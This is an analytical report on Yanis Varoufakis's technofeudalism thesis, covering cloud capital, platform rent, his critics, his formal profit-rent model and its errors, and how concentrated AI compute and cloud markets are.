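# Yanis Varoufakis's technofeudalism thesis and corporate power over AI

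## What does Varoufakis mean by cloud capital and technofeudalism?

Technofeudalism is Yanis Varoufakis's name for the economic system he believes has replaced capitalism. Varoufakis is a Greek economist who was briefly finance minister in 2015, during Greece's fight with its European creditors over austerity, and has since worked as a left-wing writer and politician.

In *Technofeudalism*, Varoufakis (2023) argues that markets and profits, on which capitalism rested, have lost their central place. Buyers and sellers increasingly meet on platforms such as amazon.com, which a single company owns and runs by algorithm. The platforms' owners grow rich more by charging for access, which he calls rent, than by making things and selling them at a profit. Markets and profits still exist in this account, as they did under medieval feudalism, but they no longer determine who holds power.

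Varoufakis names two causes, the takeover of the early, open internet by large American and Chinese companies and the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks created money for the banks while governments cut spending. Ordinary companies saw too few customers to justify new factories and bought back their own shares, but technology companies put the cheap money into servers, software and growth. He illustrates the change with a morning in August 2020 when Britain reported a 20.4% fall in national income. This was much worse than traders had expected, yet the London stock market rose by 2.3% because they foresaw more central-bank money. When he called this proof that finance had separated from capitalism, his father replied that capitalism is full of paradoxes, a view most of Varoufakis's critics would share.

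### Machines that make goods and machines that change behaviour

The argument depends on Marx's distinction between commodities, which are goods or services produced for sale, and capital goods, such as looms, tractors and industrial robots, which are made to produce commodities. Varoufakis's August 2026 essay, *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, defines cloud capital as networked machines that produce no commodities but give their owners great power to extract rent, because they deal directly with people outside anything he would call a market. He calls ordinary capital a produced means of production and cloud capital a produced means of modifying behaviour.

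Varoufakis's favourite illustration is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The user asks for music or the weather, which teaches the system her tastes. Its suggestions improve and she comes to trust them. It then steers her towards a particular product, she buys it with a click, and Amazon keeps part of the price of something it played no part in making. Television advertisements are also meant to change what people want, but they take in nothing from viewers and are the same for everyone. He thinks the two-way exchange with each individual user makes the new machines different in kind.

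Varoufakis defines cloud capital by how machines are used, so the same hardware can count as cloud capital in one use and not in another. When Amazon rents out server space or Netflix sells a subscription, the machines produce commodities like any other capital, but they act as cloud capital when Google returns a free search result or Amazon recommends a book. He divides AI products in the same way. A company's list of assets therefore doesn't show how much cloud capital it has, which becomes a difficulty later in this report.

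In the book, he defines cloud capital more broadly than in the essay, adding the software that sets the pace of warehouse workers and runs automated production lines. This software clearly does help to produce commodities. He calls the workers under it "cloud proles" and concedes that their treatment would not have surprised a nineteenth-century mill worker, but he thinks the unpaid work of everyone else has no precedent.

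These unpaid contributors are the cloud serfs, users whose posts, reviews, ratings and purchases build up a platform's capital. In an interview with New Left Review, Varoufakis contrasted Meta with James Watt, who had to pay workers to build each steam engine he sold. Much of Meta's capital, he said, comes from its users, who work on it for nothing and make it more attractive to other users. To show the scale of this, he wrote in the book that workers receive about 80% of the income at companies such as General Electric, but less than 1% at Big Tech companies. The second figure is hard to believe for Amazon, which by his own account hired 100,000 extra staff during the pandemic. His point about unpaid contributions doesn't depend on this figure, because a review site would be worth very little without reviews, whatever the company pays its engineers.

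### Fiefs, vassals and rent

A cloud fief is a digital platform on which the owner's algorithm determines who meets whom and on what terms. In the book, Varoufakis imagines a town where a man called Jeff owns every shop, takes a cut of every sale, and controls what each passer-by sees, so two people looking the same way down the street see different goods. He argues that even under a complete monopoly buyers can talk to one another and organise a boycott, whereas on amazon.com they meet only through the algorithm. In the essay, he compares the site to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, which also matched buyers with sellers without being a market.

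The comparison between Amazon and Gosplan is loose. Gosplan fixed prices, whereas independent sellers on Amazon normally set their own, and shoppers can read each other's reviews and look up the same item elsewhere. A narrower claim still holds: the owner controls the ranking and the display, and a seller whom the algorithm pushes down the page can appeal only to the owner.

Varoufakis calls these sellers vassal capitalists. They still employ workers and make goods, but they must pay for access to their customers, a payment he calls cloud rent. He models it on what Marx called absolute rent, the sum a landowner charges for mere permission to use the land. For example, in a Wired interview, *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), he likened Apple's 30% app store commission to ground rent.

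In a hypothetical example, a small manufacturer sells a bicycle on a platform for €100 after spending €55 on wages, parts and other expenses, which leaves a surplus of €45. If the platform charges 40% of the price, its owner gets €40, or 89% of the surplus, and the manufacturer keeps €5. On Varoufakis's reading, the people who built the bicycle produced all of that surplus.

Varoufakis writes that Amazon's owner nets "up to forty per cent" of the price. He gives no source for the figure, but it isn't outlandish. In its 2023 antitrust complaint against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission said the company takes close to half of every dollar a typical seller makes when using its fulfilment service. But a total like that includes storage, packing, delivery and often advertising on the site, as well as the commission on the sale. If €25 of the €40 in the example pays for storage and delivery,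 and another firm would have charged the same, the manufacturer's real costs are €80, the surplus is €20, and the rent is at most €15. She still keeps €5, but much less of the €40 is rent.

The label "technofeudalism" means something only if platform owners differ from ordinary shopkeepers in their control over access to customers and in how hard it is for a seller to go elsewhere. The size of a platform's cut can't establish that difference by itself, because a high-street bicycle shop also takes a margin and isn't considered feudal.

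### Capitalism, or something after it?

Most of the published criticism comes from the left, and much of it accepts that something important has changed. Evgeny Morozov, who writes on technology and politics, complained in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) that left and right had converged on describing the new order as feudalism, "an -ism with very few respectable friends". He holds that dispossession and coercion have always been central to capitalism. As Jacobin (2023) summarised his case, they look like a return to feudalism only to someone who has defined capitalism too narrowly. David Addison and Merle Eisenberg, in Jacobin's *Capitalism Is Changing, but Not Into “Neofeudalism”* (2025), see a shift within capitalism, not a transition out of it. Andrea Komlosy reached a similar conclusion when she reviewed the German translation in November 2026, finding the diagnosis strong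 but the name wrong because there are data centres and profits behind the cloud. The economist Daron Acemoglu also rejects the talk of technofeudalism, but he shares much of the worry and calls today's AI giants extractive.

Some of the dispute over technofeudalism concerns a related theory by the French economist Cédric Durand, which treats the big platforms as monopolists running something like a utility. Varoufakis thinks more than monopoly is involved. Morozov attacked Durand's version in *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025, according to the introduction to Durand (2025), *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*.

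Varoufakis concedes to the critics that rent is nothing new. Landlords, patent holders, monopolists and banks have all collected it, and he says that capitalism was "rentier capitalism" from the start. His case for a break from capitalism therefore rests on the claim that cloud capital works outside markets and makes no commodities. Morozov disagrees, treating Google as an ordinary capitalist firm that produces search results as commodities. The historian Henry Snow, in Jacobin's *We’re Still Living Under Capitalism, Not “Techno-Feudalism”* (2023), similarly argues that Google sells its search results to advertisers, and that advertising is a market. Varoufakis answers that the user gets the result free, and that steering her behaviour is a different business from selling her attention. But advertisers pay for the steering, so Snow's argument seems stronger for platforms that earn most of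 their money from advertising. Varoufakis's argument is stronger for Amazon's and Apple's commissions, which sellers pay for access to buyers.

Varoufakis opens his 2026 essay by denying that he ever announced a return to feudalism. He writes that history is moving forward into a new system in which capital is more dominant than before, and he had told Wired the same in April 2024. Still, readers had some reason to think he meant a return, because he writes in the preface to his book that ordinary people have "returned to our former status as serfs".

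Varoufakis has softened his position on the name. In 2023 he said capitalism was dead, in the sense that its dynamics no longer governed the economy. In 2026 he said the present order is both capitalist and technofeudal. He called whether it amounts to a break "a matter of judgement, not calculation", and said either name is defensible within Marxism. He prefers "technofeudalism" because it jolts people into noticing the change.

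The choice has practical consequences for the left, which is partly why the argument gets heated. Varoufakis told Fortune (2024) about an old communist in London who could not accept the thesis because, if it were true, organising car workers and nurses would no longer be enough. Varoufakis draws that conclusion himself, and wants an alliance that includes users and some of the smaller vassal capitalists. Snow replies with the example of Valve, a company Varoufakis once worked for, which takes 30% of sales on its Steam games store. The game companies that pay this charge are vassals in Varoufakis's scheme, and many of them force underpaid staff to work long overtime. Snow would begin by helping those staff to unionise, and fears that the feudal analysis leads to an alliance with their bosses.

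### Can a serf delete the app?

Unlike medieval serfs, platform users can simply leave, and Snow says they do so all the time. TikTok drew people away from older social networks because its algorithm was better at finding videos they liked, which Snow considers ordinary competition. Varoufakis objects that streaming services compete by offering different films rather than lower prices. Snow replies that Coca-Cola and Pepsi also sell products that only they may make.

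The first of Varoufakis's two replies is that rivalry is older than capitalism. Monasteries waged economic war on secular lords, and lords poached each other's peasants by offering better terms, so a fight between platforms over users does not prove that a market exists. This reply is reasonable but limited, because if peasants could move to a better lord and still count as serfs, mobility is weak evidence for or against feudalism.

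His second, more serious reply is that users' freedom to leave is only formal, because each post, purchase and rating makes the platform more useful to them and harder to leave. An Uber driver who moves to another app loses years of good ratings, and may have borrowed for a better car based on earlier pay. Drawing on the writer Cory Doctorow, he adds that a business that gets as little as a tenth of its revenue through Google can find the cost of switching prohibitive.

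The people stuck in these examples are drivers and sellers, whose income depends on the platform. Someone who watches short videos gives up much less by leaving. Varoufakis's appeal to Marx is also awkward, because Marx used the contrast between formal freedom and real dependence to describe wage workers, who may quit any employer but must work for someone. That was how capitalism differed from serfdom. So the reply gives good grounds for calling some platform users unfree, but it suggests that they are unfree in the way wage workers are under capitalism.

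### Telling rent from profit

Snow also objected that Alexa, the book's main example of machines that command their users, had been "a multibillion-dollar write-off". Varoufakis calls this an accounting mirage. Amazon, he says, sells the devices below cost and earns rent on the purchases they encourage, but its accountants do not credit that income to Alexa. He may be right, but if a loss on the books doesn't count against his claim, he needs other evidence for it, and he offers none. Such evidence could come from comparing what similar households spend on Amazon with and without the device.

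Varoufakis concedes that economists have always found it hard to separate profits from rents in the data, and that it is harder now because the same machines generate both. Company accounts combine the two. In the bicycle example, the €15 left after delivery has to cover the cost of running the site and some return on the money that built it. Varoufakis also describes Big Tech's wealth as a return on gigantic investments. How much of the €15 is rent depends on what return one considers normal.

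This leaves his formal model without data. The model tracks two quantities: π, the profit rate in the part of the economy that makes goods, and ρ, the cloud rent that platform owners collect for each euro they spend on machines and wages. Each has a threshold, marked with a star, and α and β are positive constants that set the speed of adjustment:

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ*)

dρ/dt = β(π* − π)

When the rate of rent extraction is above its threshold, capital moves out of production into cloud capital, and the profit rate on the capital that remains in production rises. When the profit rate is above its own threshold, cloud capital has over-accumulated and rent extraction falls. If the thresholds are fixed, the two rates cycle forever, like the numbers of predators and prey. Varoufakis predicts a long-run collapse because he also argues that both thresholds fall as cloud capital accumulates. Testing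 any of this against the record would require separate data series for the profit rate (π) and the rate of rent extraction (ρ), which he says are very hard to get.

Parts of the thesis can still be tested. Researchers can measure how much sellers pay for access to a platform, excluding delivery and other services, whether sellers' margins shrink as those charges rise, and how much it costs a driver or a shop to switch platforms. Low charges, steady margins and low switching costs would together weaken the claim that platforms extract large rents. They would not necessarily weaken the claim that capitalism has given way to something else, because Varoufakis says it may not be possible to settle that question with numbers. He cites Adam Smith, who announced a new commercial society in the 1770s when, according to Varoufakis, the feudal part of the British economy was still the larger one. By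 that standard, a low figure for cloud rent today would not count against calling the economy technofeudal.

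## How does AI enlarge the power of cloud capital, in his account?

The platforms became powerful before chatbots existed. In *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*, the full text of the August essay, Varoufakis (2026) attributes this power to older algorithms that learned by trial and error what makes people click and buy. He expects AI to bring "a massive escalation" of the same power.

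Varoufakis argues that companies can either sell AI by subscription or build it into platforms to steer people more effectively. In his account, free rivals destroy the profits from selling AI, while assistants that remember and befriend their users will be almost impossible to leave, so steering will pay better than selling. Companies that sell AI must therefore start collecting cloud rent, the platform owner's cut of other people's sales, or fail. AI does already have these two uses, and free rivals have appeared. The rest is forecast, including the claim that free rivals will wipe out AI sellers' profits, although Varoufakis often writes as if it had already happened.

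### Selling AI and steering with it

In *Can we escape AI slavery?* (February 2026), Varoufakis compares AI to Janus, the two-faced Roman god. One face is AI sold as a commodity, such as a ChatGPT subscription, which he puts in the same class as a newspaper subscription or a car lease. The other is AI used to improve the machines that already influence what people buy. He thinks the first is a bubble about to burst and the second will survive, so he can agree both with people who call AI a bubble and with people who expect it to transform the economy.

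His main example of the second face today is Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. He says its software learns each customer's habits and varies prices so much that nobody can compare them across people, times or shops. A shopper who would pay €5 for coffee priced at €4 normally keeps the €1 difference, which economists call consumer surplus, but the algorithm is meant to take that euro. He also says retailers can end up colluding through the software without their managers knowing.

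His source for Instacart is a documentary, and he gives no source for his claim that every major American retailer now copies the practice. He also concedes that charging different customers different prices is as old as markets. Even if he is right about the prices, charging someone more for coffee is different from making her want it. The example therefore supports the claim that algorithms weaken price competition, but it does little to support the claim that they change people's desires, which he says distinguishes cloud capital from ordinary capital.

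### What DeepSeek did to the price of a chatbot

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, upset the AI business in January 2025 with a chatbot that was free to the public and performed about as well as its American rivals. It charged only developers, at a fraction of OpenAI's prices. American technology shares fell sharply, losing $1 trillion in value by Varoufakis's figure. In *Cloud Capital vs AI*, written that week, Varoufakis (2025) argued that DeepSeek had turned a commodity into something free. Developers could build their own products on its model, and he expected companies such as DeepL, a German translation service, to suffer.

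Varoufakis contrasted ChatGPT with Alexa. OpenAI sells ChatGPT's answers, so a company that gives similar answers away can ruin its business. Amazon doesn't charge for Alexa's answers but takes a share of the purchases they lead to, so a free chatbot can't undercut Alexa on price.

This argument is right about price, but a free service can still lose its users to a better one. DeepSeek's chatbot was no danger to Amazon in 2025 mainly because it had no shop, warehouses or customer accounts. A rival assistant that could compare prices across shops and order from any of them would be a danger, whatever it cost. So Alexa's protection seems to come more from Amazon's store than from Alexa not being a commodity.

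Varoufakis also writes that the code underlying AI has always been open source. Researchers published many of the basic methods, but OpenAI kept the trained parameters of its leading models private. A company whose model is clearly better than the free ones can keep charging for it, so the premise depends on how far the free models lag behind and how much customers care, which the next section examines.

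By 2026 Varoufakis was also arguing that the cost of large language models grows exponentially while subscription revenue grows roughly in a straight line. If annual costs go from €1 billion to €2 billion, €4 billion and €8 billion while revenue goes from €3 billion to €4 billion, €5 billion and €6 billion, the business is profitable for three years and loses €2 billion in the fourth. But AI companies' revenues, which the next section also covers, have not grown in a straight line, and companies can choose to spend less on the next model.

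Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, lists a growing price war and the inability of key AI firms to recoup their costs among the signs that the American AI bubble has peaked. This gives some support to Varoufakis's second premise, but not to his further claim that DeepSeek's release was when Big Tech realised that selling AI had no future and turned to rent. Varoufakis cites no memo, investment plan or executive to support that claim.

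### An assistant too close to leave

In the third premise, Varoufakis expects that "very soon" an AI-powered Alexa will speak like a human and remember years of its user's purchases, moods and disappointments. It will keep her company in good times and bad, and know in advance which recommendations would annoy her. She will come to depend on it emotionally, and he says that switching to a competitor's assistant will be "closer to a heart-wrenching divorce" than to finding another online shop.

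The owner can then charge sellers more. The bicycle manufacturer in the earlier example kept €5 of a €100 sale after paying the platform €40 and covering her own costs. If cyclists buy only what their assistants suggest, she has no other way to reach them, and the owner can raise the charge to €44, leaving her €1.

The assistant's record of the user's life and her attachment to the assistant would both keep her from leaving. A law could deal with the record by requiring companies to hand it over to a rival in usable form. Varoufakis himself wants governments to start by legislating interoperability, meaning rules that make competing services work together. This is awkward for him, because in August he dismissed the theory of "surveillance capitalism" on the ground that a law giving people rights over their data would undo the change the theory describes, so the change can't have been very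 deep. By that standard, lock-in that rests on stored memories isn't deep either.

Users' attachment to AI assistants is harder to remove by law, and Varoufakis may be right about it. But he offers no evidence about how attached people become or how much their attachment affects what they buy. An assistant that keeps recommending overpriced bicycles may also lose the trust that made its advice valuable. Varoufakis expects it to learn exactly how far it can push users without losing their trust. This is possible, but users could still look up the price elsewhere while it learned.

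This premise also conflicts with the previous one, because ChatGPT can remember its users too. If people can't bear to leave an assistant that knows them, subscribers won't leave ChatGPT for a free rival, and OpenAI can keep charging them. If subscribers do leave, then memory and familiarity hold users less strongly than he thinks, and Alexa's users could leave as well. Varoufakis could answer that ChatGPT has already become cloud capital if its users are loyal and dependent. But then he couldn't separate safe AI companies from doomed ones by whether they earn rent or subscriptions, because a company can lock in its users and still earn its money from monthly fees.

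### Switch or perish

Varoufakis concludes from these premises that any company still trying to profit from selling AI "will either have to switch" to cloud rent "or perish". Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI out of the rents they already collect. OpenAI has no such income, so he expects it to run out of money unless it goes into the business of modifying behaviour.

By his own account, switching would be hard. In the appendix to the August essay, he warns that latecomers may have to invest several times as much as the first platforms did before they collect significant rent. He says this is why Elon Musk bought Twitter instead of building a network from scratch. So an independent AI company seems more likely to perish than to switch, unless one of the big platforms buys it.

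He gives a further reason in the February essay, where he likens AI infrastructure to a city's water pipes, a natural monopoly that only a handful of companies can own. This comparison fits poorly with the case of DeepSeek, which he says matched the leaders on a small budget. He could reconcile the two by saying a good model is cheap to make but expensive to run for hundreds of millions of people. He would then have to explain why the owners of the infrastructure can't make an ordinary profit by charging for its use.

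"Switch or perish" also leaves out the usual result of fierce competition, which is that companies survive with low profits. Airlines have competed away much of their profit for decades, and many still operate. AI companies could likewise survive by selling businesses a useful service at a thin margin, without collecting rent from anyone.

The forecast could be tested by whether AI companies move from subscriptions to commissions on purchases, as he expects, or earn growing profits from subscriptions. However, one of his replies to Morozov makes this test less clear. Morozov pointed out that Amazon earns most of its money by renting computing services to other companies, which looks like normal capitalism. Varoufakis answers that customers such as Uber and Airbnb use the servers to run their own cloud capital, so he counts the arrangement as a joint venture in cloud capital. On that reasoning,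 an AI company that sells subscriptions to retailers could count as having made the switch without changing its business, and the forecast would be very hard to refute.

### More tasks, less money

In *La ilusión de la productividad de la IA*, a column that newspapers began to carry in September 2026, Varoufakis (2026) extends his argument from the AI companies to the whole economy. He says that optimists and pessimists about AI share an illusion. Optimists expect enormous productivity gains, and pessimists such as Daron Acemoglu and Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs doubt them, but Varoufakis thinks AI will devastate capitalism even if the optimists are right.

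In the column, which appeared in Czech as *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity* (2026), Varoufakis argues that AI is already a great success if productivity means tasks done per hour of human work, but will very probably be a disaster if it means the money value produced per hour. Cars put saddlers and farriers out of work but created jobs for car workers, road builders and mechanics, and the total value of output grew. He allows that AI may do something similar in China for a while, because companies there combine it with robots that make things. Western companies use it mostly in services, where he expects it to eliminate many more jobs than it creates, among paralegals, programmers, translators, accountants and teachers. He also expects it to turn markets into fiefs, so that the profits of ordinary sellers become cloud rent. He predicts that both changes will shrink markets, and that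 total wages and the profit rate of capitalist firms will collapse.

Suppose a translator does four pages an hour at €25 a page and earns €100. With AI she does 40 pages an hour, but the price drops to €2 a page, so she earns €80. She translates ten times as many pages for a fifth less money. This can easily happen in one trade.

That doesn't mean it will happen everywhere at once. A client who used to pay €100 for four pages now pays €8 and has €92 to spend on something else, which is how earlier inventions that destroyed jobs also created them. Statisticians would also adjust for the fall in price and record a large rise in the translator's productivity. For the total money value of output to shrink, the €92 has to end up with someone who doesn't spend it. Varoufakis thinks it will end up with the cloudalists, but he also says they will invest it in more AI-powered platforms. Investment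 is spending too, and it pays the people who make chips and build data centres. His conclusion holds only if this spending supports far fewer jobs and much less ordinary profit than the spending it replaces. That may be true, since a finished data centre employs few people, but he doesn't argue for it.

Storm's warning about a price war fits Varoufakis's account, but Storm is a pessimist in the column's sense and expects AI's net effect on productivity to be disappointing. He and Varoufakis could therefore agree that a crash is coming while disagreeing about whether the technology works.

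### A cycle without a collapse

Varoufakis's more formal case for a collapse is the model introduced earlier, which links the profit rate in production (π) to the rate of cloud rent (ρ):

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ*)

dρ/dt = β(π* − π)

He gives no numbers, so this example uses simple ones. α and β both equal 1, the profit threshold (π*) is 10% and the rent threshold (ρ*) is 20%. Profit starts at 10% and rent at 25%. Because rent is above its threshold, profit begins to rise, and once profit passes 10%, rent begins to fall. The exact solution, in per cent, is π = 10 + 5 sin t and ρ = 20 + 5 cos t, where t is time.

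| Time | Profit rate | Rent rate | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | Profit rises, rent falls |
| 1.6 | 15% | 20% | Both fall |
| 3.1 | 10% | 15% | Profit falls, rent rises |
| 4.7 | 5% | 20% | Both rise |
| 6.3 | 10% | 25% | The cycle starts again |

These are the four phases that Varoufakis describes in words. Profit moves between 5% and 15% and rent between 15% and 25% indefinitely. The swings stay the same size because the equations keep (π − π*)² + (ρ − ρ*)² constant.

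The collapse therefore depends entirely on his added assumption of falling thresholds. Lower thresholds move the whole cycle down but don't make it smaller. Once the profit threshold drops below 5%, firms make losses at the bottom of each cycle, which is possible. But once the rent threshold drops below 5%, rent turns negative too, which would mean that platforms regularly paid the sellers they host. With both thresholds at zero, each rate would swing between −5% and 5%. Varoufakis says that both rates tend towards zero, but that would also require the swings to die out, and nothing in his equations makes them do so. He borrowed the approach from a 1967 model by the economist Richard Goodwin, but his simpler version lacks the feature that keeps Goodwin's variables from falling below zero.

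Varoufakis's wording doesn't always match his equations either. Just before the first equation, he introduces ρ* as the level of rent above which profit falls, but in the equation profit rises when rent is above ρ*. Only the version in the equation produces a cycle. If profit fell instead and the second equation stayed the same, profit in the example would reach zero after about 1.4 units of time, while rent passed 31% and kept rising.

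The comparison with predators and prey is also backwards. He casts cloud capital as the predator and production as its prey. Predators multiply when prey is plentiful, but in his equations rent falls when profits are high and profits rise when rent is high, so profit behaves like the predator. The equations could still be right for rates of return, since capital that leaves production may raise the return on the capital that remains. But they don't describe a parasite starving its host, which is how he explains the model outside the appendix.

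### Why the thresholds are supposed to fall

Varoufakis's proof that the profit threshold falls starts from γ, the share of machines in a platform's spending. He compares it with η, the percentage by which rents rise when the stock of cloud capital rises by 1%. Suppose a platform spends €80 on machines and €20 on wages and collects €30 in rent. Its rent rate is 30% and γ is 0.8. The platform then buys 10% more machines, which raises its spending to €108. If rents rise by 9% (η = 0.9), it collects €32.70 and the rent rate rises to 30.3%. If they rise by only 5% (η = 0.5), it collects €31.50 and the rent rate falls to 29.2%. So more cloud capital raises the rent rate only when γ is less than η, as he correctly states in his proof.

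In the paragraph headed "Intuition", he reverses this, writing that the rent rate rises when γ is greater than η. Two separate republications of the essay contain the same reversal, so a copying error in one of them can't explain it. The slip is easy to correct, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

A bigger problem remains after the correction, because the profit rate appears in neither γ nor η. Comparing them therefore can't identify the profit rate at which the rent rate stops rising, which is what the profit threshold means. Varoufakis argues that platforms will spend less on wages as users do more of the work unpaid, that γ and η will therefore both rise, and that the profit threshold must fall. But if both rise, the threshold could move either way. Strong network effects, which he stresses elsewhere, could even push η above 1. Since γ stays below 1 as long as the platform employs anyone,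 the rent rate would then keep rising with every new machine. He also states that the rent threshold must fall as ordinary production becomes more mechanised, but he doesn't derive this.

Varoufakis says he can't predict from his analysis how long the cycles will last or when the end will come. He also expects the cloudalists to delay the end, much as finance, empire and neoliberalism prolonged capitalism. He says they will issue private digital dollars, merge with the state and its armed forces, and spread an ideology he calls "techlordism", which justifies replacing human workers with machines. Each delay, he says, makes the eventual crisis worse. His prediction of collapse is therefore very hard to test, because he could interpret years of healthy profits as a delay that will make the crash bigger.

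## Do compute, data and platforms put AI in the hands of a few firms?

The August essay contains one statistic on how concentrated cloud capital is. Varoufakis writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two-thirds of the world's capacity in cloud services, the computing power that customers rent over the internet. He credits this to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, but Synergy's figure measures spending, not capacity. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives the three companies 63% of what businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy's figures for a year later: 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, or 61% together. (CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives 67% for the quarter in between. A six-point fall in three months is hard to believe,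 so the two totals probably aren't comparable.)

Synergy also measures data-centre capacity. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets*, which presents Synergy's data, reports that the three firms hold 57% of hyperscale capacity, which is the capacity of data centres belonging to 21 large cloud and internet companies. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that hyperscale sites held 48% of all data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Multiplying the two shares gives the three firms roughly 27% of the total.

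However, most of those buildings are used for ordinary computing, while AI needs specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who buys these chips, estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Measure | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% |
| Hyperscale data-centre capacity, early 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 57% |
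| All data-centre capacity, around the end of 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | about 27% |
| AI chips, end of 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle | 71% |

So Varoufakis cites the wrong measure, but the one that matters most for AI, ownership of AI chips, supports him. That ownership is highly concentrated and became more so over those two years.

### Water pipes and data centres

AI infrastructure is concentrated, but that doesn't make it the natural monopoly Varoufakis calls it. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. Nobody lays a second set of water pipes down the same street, for example, because it would cost as much as the first and serve the same houses. But several companies are building data centres and taking customers from one another. Amazon's share of cloud spending fell by three percentage points in the year to the third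 quarter of 2026, and Google's rose by three. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered Synergy's top ten with 3% of the market, and Anthropic entered with 2%.

These newcomers arrived during a boom in cloud spending, which rose 55% in a year to $168 billion a quarter. The three leaders could therefore lose a little of their share and still take in about 50% more than a year earlier. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that he expected consolidation and that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit, so today's rivalry may not last.

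The leading AI labs mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and Anthropic 1.2 million. Both own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. They also compete for it with everyone else, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

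This dependence is expensive for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's November filing for a stock market listing blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, equal to roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Much of the money is for its own dedicated infrastructure, meant to replace the expensive short-term rentals. This supports Varoufakis's claim that AI companies can't do without the infrastructure owners, though Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on them.

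### Is a server landlord a feudal lord?

Morozov's objection that renting out servers is ordinary capitalist business is strongest here. Varoufakis replies that Amazon's servers run software for industrial robots, which is traditional capital, but also run Amazon's own shop and the platforms of companies like Uber. He adds that feudal estates also contained capital goods, so some ordinary production on these servers doesn't refute his thesis.

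He then cites the Amazon outage of 2025, which hit some 2,000 companies and prompted more than 8.1 million reports of what he calls "cloud capital failures". But the services he names include banking sites, the language-course seller Duolingo and Signal, a non-profit messaging app with no advertising. They depend on Amazon, but that doesn't make them machines for changing people's behaviour.

Rented server space and paid access to an AI model are both commodities by Varoufakis's own definition, so the 61% share measures concentration in a business he classes as capitalist. Supplying a technofeudal business doesn't make the supplier technofeudal, even if that business couldn't operate without it. The owners of scarce chips may well charge more than they could under stronger competition, but that would be monopoly rent, which he says capitalism has always had.

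Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, avoids this difficulty in her account of the same three companies. In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), she argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google steer AI start-ups without owning them, through minority stakes, research partnerships and computing credits. Microsoft, for example, held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it. Rikap calls such companies intellectual monopolies because they turn knowledge that many others helped produce into their own assets.

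Her theory can treat server rental as an ordinary sale, so it fits the cloud business better than his does. It is less clear how much control the three companies get from renting out servers. Anthropic rents from all three and from SpaceX, which makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. Google also rents from SpaceX, so even a major cloud provider can be short of servers.

### Data as land, and data as a fence

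Varoufakis criticises writers who compare personal data to land that Big Tech has fenced off and now charges others to use. He calls this "data fetishism". He argues that a landlord can collect rent while doing nothing, whereas Big Tech's wealth comes from enormous investments in machines. Profiting from information about customers is also not new. Free television sold viewers' attention to advertisers, and targeted advertising does the same more precisely.

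He also quotes a private comment from Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who thinks people's posts and searches are "low volume and noisy" and that AI will learn more by asking questions. If Assange is right, a large store of old posts is worth less than many people assume.

This is hard to reconcile with what Varoufakis wrote about DeepSeek in January 2025. He said AI was "quasi-private" because it was trained on huge amounts of privatised data, which he described as stolen from the public. On that account, data did act as a barrier to competitors. But DeepSeek overcame it without Google's or Meta's private records, so the barrier can't have been very strong. Much of the text used to train language models came from public web pages, which any company with enough computers could copy.

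The two positions are compatible if data is important to AI but rarely exclusive to one firm. The exception is a platform's record of what its users buy and ask for, which rivals can't copy. Even then, the advantage comes from running the platform that collects the record.

In the same article, he cites a leaked Google memo warning that free models would leave OpenAI without protection. He dates it to 2017, before OpenAI had released its first GPT model, but the memo leaked in May 2023. The correct date puts the warning at the start of the boom in AI sales. Three and a half years later, OpenAI's revenue had reached $10 billion a quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

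### Adverts, assistants and groceries

OpenAI has taken some steps towards the business that Varoufakis says it must enter to survive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called adverts a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), but the company began showing them in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced in August that adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers. The company's pitch is that people come to ChatGPT while they are making decisions, such as which software to buy.

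Advertising grew fast to reach a billion dollars in less than 200 days, but that is only about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, and about 2% of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at roughly $50 billion a year by the end of September. Most of that revenue now comes from businesses. Adverts are also a weak example of cloud rent because, as Snow said of Google, selling advertising is a market. A commission would be a better example. OpenAI tried charging one in September 2025, when it let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee on each purchase.

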